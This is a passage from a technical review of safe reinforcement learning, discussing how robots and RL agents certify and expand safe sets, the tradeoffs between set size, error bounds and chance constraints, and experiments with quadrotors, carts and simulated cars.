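The three readings give safety margins of 1.9, 1.2 and 0.4. After the third, the Gaussian process puts the target's margin between −0.9 and −0.1, so the target is almost certainly unsafe. No other cell has a loss below 1, and the robot has already certified a cell with a loss of 1. It can stop, although it hasn't determined the safety of seven of the twelve cells. If its operator had accepted a loss within 1 of the best, the robot could have stopped one reading earlier.

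The test saves much less exploration when the best remaining candidate keeps turning out to be unsafe, because the robot moves on to the next best each time and may end up exploring nearly everything.

### Two aims when the dynamics are unknown

In their 2025 paper, Prajapat and colleagues extend both aims to agents with unknown dynamics. The agent now certifies a policy for the next H steps. The pessimistic policy set contains the policies that satisfy all the constraints and end in a known safe set under every model that fits the data. The optimistic policy set contains those that do so under at least one of these models, with a margin of ε.

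Suppose the cart's brakes deliver between 4 and 6 m/s², and the cart is 10 m from the wall. If a policy starts braking at 8.5 m/s, the cart needs at most 9.0 m to stop, so the policy is in both sets. If it starts braking at 9.5 m/s, the cart needs 11.3 m with the weakest brakes and 7.5 m with the strongest, so the policy is only in the optimistic set (if ε is small). If it starts braking at 11.5 m/s, the cart needs 11.0 m even with the strongest brakes, so the policy is in neither set.

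The broader aim is to certify every policy that is safe for the real system with a margin of ε and connected to policies the agent can already certify. This prepares the agent for any task it may later get. The narrower aim is to find one policy whose return is within Kε of the best return among these policies, where K is a constant that depends on the problem.

Unknown dynamics make either aim harder, because the agent can't steer exactly to the state it wants to measure. Prajapat and colleagues address this by having the agent follow a pessimistically safe policy that would pass through an uncertain state under at least one plausible model. If the real path stays close to the predicted one, the agent measures that state. If the path strays, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the agent has recorded useful data at that point.

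For this argument to work, the planned state must be more uncertain than the measurements the agent is willing to accept. If a useful measurement is one with an error range of at least ε_c, the plan has to aim for a range of at least

ε_d = ε_c + L_w S (ε_c + η),

where η is the largest possible noise, L_w limits how fast the error range changes between states, and S adds up how much errors can grow over the plan. With no noise, L_w = 0.1, a 31-step plan and a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the dynamics, ε_d is about 19 times ε_c. The noise term also means that the agent can't reach an arbitrarily small tolerance ε.

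### When the agent may stop

SageDynX, the algorithm for the narrower aim, compares two returns. The optimistic return is the highest that any policy in the optimistic set could achieve under any plausible model. The pessimistic return is what the best certified policy achieves under the average model, minus the most that model error could reduce that return. SageDynX stops when the difference is at most Kε.

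Suppose Kε is 5. If the optimistic return is 100 and the pessimistic return is 82, the agent continues to explore. If new data change these to 93 and 89, it stops, because the best safe policy has a return of at most 93 and its own has a return of at least 89. It may still have little data on how the system behaves elsewhere.

The allowance for model error can delay this moment considerably, because an early error affects every later state. With an error range of 0.01 at each of 31 steps, and a reward that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the allowance is about 5 if errors don't grow and about 84 if they grow by 20% per step.

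Until it stops, SageDynX looks for policies that are certain to be safe and lead to informative states. The designer can make it favour states near the optimistic path.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never breaks a constraint and achieves its aim after at most n* rounds. Here n* is the largest n that satisfies

n / (β_n γ_n) ≤ 8H_c / (ε_c² log(1 + H_c/σ²)),

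where σ describes the noise and H_c is the planning horizon plus the time the agent may need to cross the safe set. The total number of steps is at most n*H_c. This limit is the same for both aims, because in the worst case even the narrower one requires learning the dynamics everywhere the agent can safely go.

The proof assumes that the agent can steer between any two states in its initial safe set. The narrower aim also requires the agent to know the dynamics inside that set to within ε_c from the start. The guarantee on return covers only the next H steps, so a policy that earns a high return over those steps could still leave the system in a poor state for later ones.

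### How many samples any method needs

A better algorithm could not avoid all of this cost. Prajapat and colleagues consider a system whose next state depends only on the control, where the reward is the state itself. Finding the best control then amounts to finding the highest point of an unknown function from noisy readings, a problem with known lower bounds. For functions described by the squared exponential kernel, a common choice for very smooth functions, any method needs on the order of

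(σ²/ε²) · (log(B/ε))^(d/2)

samples in the worst case, where d is the number of state variables and B limits how irregular the function can be. Their own method needs at most about (1/ε²) · (log(1/ε))^(2d).

Both expressions grow mainly as 1/ε², and Prajapat and colleagues describe the method as close to optimal. But the logarithms matter more as d grows. With ε = 0.01, B = σ = 1 and other constants ignored, the two expressions differ by a factor of about 10 for one state variable and about 9,500 for four. The gap is even larger for the Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions.

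The lower bound applies even when the goal is only a near-optimal return, so no stopping rule can guarantee that goal-directed expansion will save samples on every task. Goal-directed expansion can still save many samples on some tasks.

### A drone and a racing car

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated drone tracing a heart shape in wind and a simulated car following a racing track. Neither agent knew its exact dynamics. One comparison agent never learned from new data. Another explored first and pursued the reward afterwards, much like ActSafe. Its exploration phase lasted 500 steps for the drone and 1,000 steps, or one minute of driving, for the car.

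The team added up how far each agent was from the position of an agent that knew the dynamics exactly. On both tasks, SageDynX's total was about a tenth of the other two agents' totals, averaged over ten runs. SageDynX strayed from the best path at first to gather data, then quickly came close to it. The team observed no constraint violations, and the car's controller needed about 32 of the 60 milliseconds available per step.

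The comparison probably overstates the benefit of a good stopping rule. The team fixed the length of the exploration phase in advance, and a shorter phase might have left the two-stage agent at much less of a disadvantage. The experiments also departed from the theory. The agents checked safety on only 15 sampled models per task, without the extra safety margins that the proof requires for such a check.

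A third test, on a pendulum, shows more directly how a small pessimistic set can limit performance. The agent that didn't learn avoided high speeds because it could not verify that they were safe under its uncertain model, and ended up far from the best path. SageDynX moved steadily closer to that path as its model improved. Some of this gain may have come from better predictions rather than from the larger set of certified policies.

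### A safe set that grows towards reward

The direction of expansion can also follow from the way an agent learns. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy for reward and safety together. Their method is model-free, but it learns the same kind of safety value as the reachability methods described earlier. Without the disturbances in their version, the value of an action is

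Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{r, g} + γ min{r + E[V(s′)], Y(s, a)}.

Here r is the reward, g is the current safety margin multiplied by a constant K, and V(s′) is the value of the best next action. Y is the safety value of the current policy, on the same scale as g. Y caps the expected reward, so an action that leads to failure gets a low value even if its expected reward is high.

The policy's safe set contains the states from which this policy, rather than the safest possible one, avoids failure. Because the policy is trained to earn reward, Rao and colleagues expect the set to grow first in the direction of high reward and only later towards the maximal safe set. In their example, a cart carrying a pole had to stay within 0.8 m of the centre and earned reward for moving right. The estimated set grew towards the right-hand limit first, then spread to the rest.

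This example covers only one task. The boundary comes from a neural network's estimate, not a certificate, and Rao and colleagues do not claim that the method is safe during training. The method has no rule for stopping early, so reward affects the order in which the set grows but not its intended final size.

If the constant K is too low, it can make the policy too cautious. In a small problem that Rao and colleagues solved exactly, a moving point had to stay within 1 unit of the centre while the reward drew it towards 1.2. With K = 20,000, the policy earned the best safe return. The return was lower by 0.54 on average with K = 10,000 and by 5.6 with K = 1,000, though the policy never broke the constraint. When K is too low, Y limits the value of safe states near the boundary as well, so the policy avoids them as if its safe set were smaller. But on larger tasks, a very high K can make training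 unstable.

### When reward ends the search too soon

Using reward to guide the expansion is risky if the agent considers only what it has already certified as safe. For example, the purely reward-seeking rule in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* could stop expanding before it reached the true safe optimum. Wachi and Sui saw a similar failure on a randomly generated grid, where SafeExpOpt-MDP sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because its safe set had not grown enough.

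The optimistic comparison prevents this for the polishing machine. After runs at speeds 3, 2 and 4, the best reward is 5, but speed 8 might be safe and could earn up to 11, so the agent keeps exploring. Runs at speeds 5 and 6.5 certify speed 8 as safe and lower its highest possible reward from 11 to 8. The agent tries it, earns 8 and stops, because no other speed could earn more.

The upper limit of 11 depends on the owner's knowledge that the reward changes by at most 2 per unit of speed. If the owner also knew that no speed can earn more than 5, the agent could stop after its first run at speed 3. If the owner knew of no limit on the reward or how fast it changes, any untested speed might be the best one, and the agent would have to keep expanding the safe set until it had tested or ruled out every speed it could safely reach.

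## Arguments for and against a larger safe set

Even if a designer could enlarge the safe set without the usual measurements and computation, it wouldn't be clear that the agent should use the extra states, because mistakes are often hardest to correct there.

### What the agent gains from more room

The nesting argument shows that a larger safe set never lowers the highest return the agent can reach, as long as the filter does nothing except keep the system in the set. This supports Oh and colleagues' advice to use the most permissive filter available.

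The filter also corrects the agent less in the states it already visits, because every action that keeps the system in the smaller set also keeps it in the larger one. This matters most during training. On-policy algorithms learn only from actions chosen by their current policy, so they learn little while the safety controller is acting. Herbert and colleagues consider off-policy algorithms better suited to switching between the agent and the safety controller, because they can use data from any controller. Esmaeili and colleagues write that a filter typically corrects one action at a time and ignores the long-term task, so frequent corrections can keep the agent from exploring well or finding a good policy.

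A larger safe set may not reduce the total number of corrections, though, because the agent may use the extra room to drive faster and reach the new boundary as often as it reached the old one. When the cart drives to the wall, for instance, the fastest permitted path follows the boundary for every certified braking rate.

### Recovery from more states

A larger safe set can also make the system itself safer. Suppose the cart is 10 m from the wall and its backup policy brakes at 3.2 m/s², so the safe set includes speeds up to 8 m/s at that distance. If another robot bumps the cart from behind and raises its speed to 9 m/s, the cart will hit the wall at 4.1 m/s even with the backup policy braking. A backup policy that brakes at 5 m/s² would stop it after 8.1 m. Similarly, the learned quadrotor backup policy of Yun and colleagues recovered from about twice as many of the sampled states just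 below the ceiling as the hand-designed one.

This benefit comes from the better backup policy. If the cart's backup had always braked at 5 m/s², but the designer could prove only 3.2, the cart would have stopped after the bump under either certificate. An operator could still use the larger certificate to check whether the backup could take over a cart already moving at 9 m/s.

The agent can lose the added safety by moving closer to the new boundary. If the stronger backup lets the cart travel at 10 m/s, the same bump takes it to 11 m/s, and it hits the wall at 4.6 m/s even with full braking. A designer can avoid this by certifying the large set and confining the agent to a smaller one inside it. If the cart is limited to 9 m/s and keeps full braking in reserve, it can travel 1 m/s faster than before and still stop in time after the bump.

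### When the error bound is wrong

All of this assumes that the certificate is correct. Fisac and colleagues describe the dilemma a designer faces in choosing the error bound. A wide bound shrinks the safe set and restricts the learner, while a bound too narrow to cover the real dynamics can invalidate the safety guarantee. They tested both cases by flying quadrotors in a room with a 2.8 m ceiling.

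In the first flight, which began in free fall, the cautious bound of ±1.5 m/s² led to repeated interventions. These slowed the learning algorithm because it was on-policy, and it needed about 40 seconds before it could climb towards its target and stay in control for longer stretches.

For the other two flights, the team added an online check of the error bound. New measurements keep updating the Gaussian process after the computer has calculated a safe set. The check uses them to find the probability that the true error in the current state still lies within the bound behind that set:

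λ = Φ((upper limit − m)/s) − Φ((lower limit − m)/s),

where m and s are the updated mean and standard deviation of the error, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the original estimate was 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², so the 95% bound runs from −0.98 to 0.98. If new measurements move the mean to 0.8 and the standard deviation stays the same, λ falls from 95% to 64%. When λ drops below a chosen threshold, the safety controller takes over and steers towards safer states until confidence recovers.

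In the second flight, the quadrotor began with hand-tuned settings and the same ±1.5 m/s² bound, but it could now learn a better bound as it flew. After 10 seconds it had enough data to compute a new safe set, which was ready about 2 seconds later. That set was too large. The measured errors soon approached the edge of the new bound, and the online check triggered the safety controller several times, which kept the quadrotor away from the ground. The next set used 20 seconds of data and was larger than the original but smaller than the second. The quadrotor went back to following its path, and the check triggered no more interventions. Its path eventually left the original cautious set but stayed inside the final set for the whole flight, including the time before that set had been computed.

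The third flight tested an unexpected disturbance. A lighter quadrotor followed a slow up-and-down path with a fixed bound of ±2 m/s², which was ample for its normal errors. After about 45 seconds, the team switched on a fan on the floor that blew at the quadrotor from the side. Without the online check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. With the check, the safety controller detected the mismatch near the floor and kept the quadrotor out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

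The fan test also shows the risk of relying on caution alone. The designers had chosen a wide bound, which made the safe set small, but the certificate was still wrong once the fan was on. The online check helped because it reacted to the error, regardless of the set's size.

However, this evidence comes from only one pair of flights, and the fan may have been a fairly easy case. Its effect grew as the quadrotor approached the floor, so the first signs appeared while there was still room to climb. A fault that appeared suddenly at the boundary would give no such warning.

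The check in these flights also guarantees only that the safety controller will probably keep the safety value V from falling at that moment. Fisac and colleagues derive a stronger check from the fact that a safe set contains many smaller ones. Under the model, for any α ≥ 0, the set of states with V(s) ≥ α is control-invariant. For the cart, these are the states from which it can stop at least α metres short of the wall. If the system is inside one of these sets and the error bound holds everywhere on that set's edge, the safety controller can keep it there forever, even if the bound is wrong further out.

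The stronger check calculates the probability that such a set exists. This requires checking the bound at many points on each edge at once. The available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points efficiently, so the team used the local check.

### Larger sets from weaker promises

A designer can also enlarge the set without learning anything new by accepting a weaker guarantee, for example by lowering the confidence level of the error bound. Suppose the unmodelled push on the cart has an estimated mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m/s². With a 95% bound, the certified speed at 10 m from the wall is 7.8 m/s. An 80% bound raises it to 8.6 m/s, and a 99.9% bound lowers it to 5.8 m/s.

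The agent may not be able to use all of the extra safe set that a lower confidence level provides. As Fisac and colleagues point out, later measurements are more likely to cast doubt on a narrow bound, and the online check then hands control to the safety controller. If the check's threshold is close to the original confidence level, small deviations trigger an intervention, but if it is much lower, the error may exceed the bound before the safety controller reacts.

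Random noise is a different problem because it adds a new risk at every step. Esmaeili and colleagues distinguish two kinds of guarantee. A set is safe in expectation if the average state stays inside it. It is safe in probability if the state itself stays inside with probability at least 1 − ε, a requirement known as a chance constraint.

Suppose a machine's position must stay below 10 m, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m affects each move. Under safety in expectation, the controller may aim for exactly 10 m, and symmetric noise will then break the limit about half the time. To reduce the risk, the controller has to aim k standard deviations short of the limit. Esmaeili and colleagues use

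k = √((1 − ε)/ε).

This rule follows from a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality. For any distribution, the chance of exceeding the mean by at least k standard deviations is at most 1/(1 + k²), and setting this bound equal to ε gives the formula. The formula gives 4.4 standard deviations for a risk of 5% and 2.0 for a risk of 20%. If the designer knows that the noise is Gaussian, 1.6 standard deviations are enough for 5%.

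| Rule | Furthest point the controller may aim for | Risk if the noise is Gaussian | Highest risk for any noise with this standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety in expectation | 10.0 m | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 5%, assuming Gaussian noise | 9.2 m | 5% | 27% |
| 20%, any distribution | 9.0 m | 2.3% | 20% |
| 5%, any distribution | 7.8 m | Under 0.001% | 5% |

The stated risk level is therefore a poor guide to how cautious a method is. The 5% rule for Gaussian noise lets the machine get closer to the limit than the 20% rule for any distribution. Esmaeili and colleagues assume Gaussian noise but use the distribution-free rule, so their filter is stricter than it has to be. The gap between the two rules grows when several constraints share the risk. If a six-sided set has a total risk of 10%, each side gets 1.7%, which requires a margin of 7.7 standard deviations under the distribution-free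 rule and 2.1 under the Gaussian rule. A designer who can show that the noise is Gaussian can use the smaller margin without exceeding the permitted risk.

The stated level also depends on the noise staying as the designer measured it. With a margin of 1 m, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m breaks the limit 2.3% of the time. If the standard deviation doubles to 1 m, this rises to 16%, although ε in the controller's settings has not changed.

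In simulation, Esmaeili and colleagues found that a controller designed without accounting for the noise variance often broke the constraints. They also tested how much a probabilistic guarantee reduces return. An optimal controller with no safety measures had a cost of 136,270 and broke the constraints in all 100 runs. The safe controller alone had a cost of 137,360 and broke none. A mixture that used only as much of the safe controller as each step required also broke none, at a cost of 136,520, or 0.2% more than the optimal controller. This is encouraging, but the example had only two state variables, and the team did not vary the risk level.

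### Promises that expire

Chance constraints often cover only a limited number of steps. *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri, 2025) limits the total risk over N steps to ε by allowing a risk of ε/N at each step. This works because the chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the individual chances. For a total risk of 5% over 50 steps, each step may have a risk of 0.1%.

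*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar guarantee. From every state in its safe sets, some policy keeps the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. If the system is still inside after N steps, the guarantee applies again, but the risk accumulates. At ten steps a second, a 95% guarantee over 50 steps covers five seconds. Over 100 seconds, or 20 such periods, the guaranteed probability of staying inside falls to 0.95²⁰, about 36%.

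A guarantee that covers only a short time can make a safe set look much larger than it is. For instance, a half-second guarantee would count the cart as safe when it is 10 m from the wall, moving at 12 m/s and bound to crash. However, a strict guarantee is not always possible. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so a large enough disturbance can carry the system out of any bounded set. Requiring certainty would then leave no safe set at all, and the best available guarantee is a clearly stated chance constraint.

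Hashimoto and colleagues point out that choosing and certifying a set with the same data also weakens a guarantee. Suppose a program tries 100 unsafe sets, and noisy data give each a 5% chance of passing a safety test. About five will pass, and the program may pick one of them. With fresh data, that set would have only a 5% chance of passing again. They propose using one batch of data to find a candidate set and an independent batch to certify it. The second batch must not depend on what the agent has learned, and each later candidate needs another fresh batch or one set aside in advance.

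### Working close to the edge

The best safe policy often takes the system along the boundary of the safe set, where small errors in sensing or timing can cause a failure. The cart needs the full 10 m to stop from 10 m/s. The table shows how much lower the speed limit at that distance must be to allow for some ordinary faults.

| Possible fault | Highest speed reading allowed when the distance reading is 10 m |
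|---|---|
| None | 10.0 m/s |
| Readings off by up to 0.2 m and 0.2 m/s | 9.7 m/s |
| Brakes respond 0.1 s late | 9.5 m/s |
| Brakes have worn from 5 to 4.5 m/s² | 9.5 m/s |
| All three | 8.8 m/s |

Some of these reductions correct errors in the certificate. A cart whose brakes are worn or respond late can't stop in time from 10 m/s, so that state was never in its maximal safe set. The allowance for sensor error, however, excludes some safe states because the controller can't reliably distinguish them from unsafe ones.

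A fixed margin reduces the space available to the agent even when nothing is wrong. The alternative is a safe set that shrinks when confidence falls. In the approach that Herbert and colleagues build on, a system whose measurements contradict the old error bound retreats to one of the smaller nested sets where the bound still holds. It stays there until the computer has calculated a new safe set.

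Herbert and colleagues say this temporary set tends to be overly conservative, so they try to shorten the wait. For a quadrotor model with ten state variables, the calculation took 3.1 hours even after they split the model into three parts. Starting from the old safety values instead of from scratch cut this to 22 minutes, and solving the problem on a coarse grid first cut it to 2 minutes. In simulated flights in wind, updates took about 3.4 minutes on average. That is short enough for contraction to be temporary, although a quadrotor at the edge of its set must still have time to retreat.

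Hashimoto and colleagues describe an optional rule that accepts a new safe set only if it contains the old one. This stops random estimation errors from shrinking the set, but it also keeps old states in the set when new data give good reason to doubt that they are safe. That could be dangerous in a system that wears out or operates in changing weather.

Their experiment gives some idea of how much caution near the boundary reduces performance. A simulated car too weak to drive straight up a hill had to rock back and forth to build up speed. The goal began at position 0.5, close to the safety limit at 0.6. The team trained two standard algorithms, DQN and SARSA, with and without a safety filter, 30 times each.

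| | Runs with no unsafe step | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| DQN without filter | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| DQN with filter | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA without filter | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| SARSA with filter | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Hashimoto and colleagues think SARSA reached the goal less often because the filter restricted the vigorous movements the car needed near the boundary. With 30 runs, SARSA's drop from 23 to 20 could easily be chance, as could DQN's rise from 23 to 28. The experiment shows a much clearer improvement in safety, but the theorem does not guarantee it, because the team used a tuning parameter in place of the theoretical confidence level.

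### What happens when the safety threshold moves

Few experiments vary how far an agent may go and count both its failures and its successes. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) did this in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, with a policy that had to reach any position the operator chose. They first trained a separate safety policy in simulation. A neural network then estimated, from the worst 10% of predicted outcomes, how many steps the safety policy would need to return the system to a calm state.

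The safety policy takes over when this estimate exceeds one threshold and returns control when it falls below another. A higher threshold lets the agent go further from the calm states, as a longer recovery horizon does. Once the safety policy has been trained, the method needs no model of the dynamics, but it offers no formal guarantee.

The team tested three pairs of thresholds on a cart that balanced a pole, with 12 training runs for the main comparison:

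- When both thresholds were 30 steps, the agent never failed but reached few of its goals.
- When both were 70 steps, it reached more goals but failed very often.
- When the safety policy took over at 70 steps and handed back control at 30, the agent had the best balance of the three. It reached about 70% of its goals, with at most 27 failures in any run of 500,000 steps.

An agent with no safety measures reached about 98% of the goals but failed far more often. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues attribute the gap in goals reached to goals near the end of the track, which the safety policy kept the cart from reaching.

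This is the clearest evidence here that a stricter limit improves safety but worsens task performance. But the thresholds don't transfer to other systems. On a simulated drone, equal thresholds were the safest, and different ones made it less stable. The drone failed at most seven times in a million-step run and reached almost as many goals as the agent without safety measures, though its results varied more.

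The threshold was only part of the problem in the failures on the cart. With the 70/30 setting, every failure happened while the safety policy was in control, so the switch had come too late. Before a typical failure, the networks' estimates of the recovery time differed widely, a sign that the networks had been trained on too little data from such states. The results also depended heavily on which safety policy was used. With the same thresholds, one policy had no failures in its three runs, while the worst had more than 25. Better training or a check for disagreement between the networks might therefore prevent many failures without lowering the threshold.

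### Size and false certification

A smaller set can also be wrongly certified as safe. Esmaeili and colleagues compared their method with an older one that ignored the variance of the noise and certified only a single ellipsoid. The older method broke the constraints, while theirs stayed safe with a larger set. They attribute the failures to the neglected variance. But the runs started almost on the edge of the constraint set, possibly outside the single ellipsoid, so the set's small size could also have contributed to the failures.

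The objection about wrong error bounds is therefore mainly to false certification. The same is true of the objection to weaker guarantees when a designer presents a five-second guarantee as a permanent one. If the designer states the risk openly, the dispute is about how much risk is acceptable in exchange for benefits such as a larger safe set.

A larger safe set makes false certification more likely in practice. The error bound has to be right at the set's boundary, and as the set grows, the boundary moves into faster or less familiar states, where data are scarcer. An agent at the boundary also has no margin for a fault the designer didn't list, even if the certificate covers every listed fault.

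A larger safe set can also make a failure worse. Suppose the cart's brakes deliver only 2.5 m/s², but one designer has wrongly certified 5 m/s² and another 3.2 m/s². At 10 m from the wall, the first certificate allows 10 m/s and the second 8 m/s. If each cart brakes fully from its limit, the first hits the wall at 7.1 m/s and the second at 3.7 m/s, with about a quarter of the first cart's energy.
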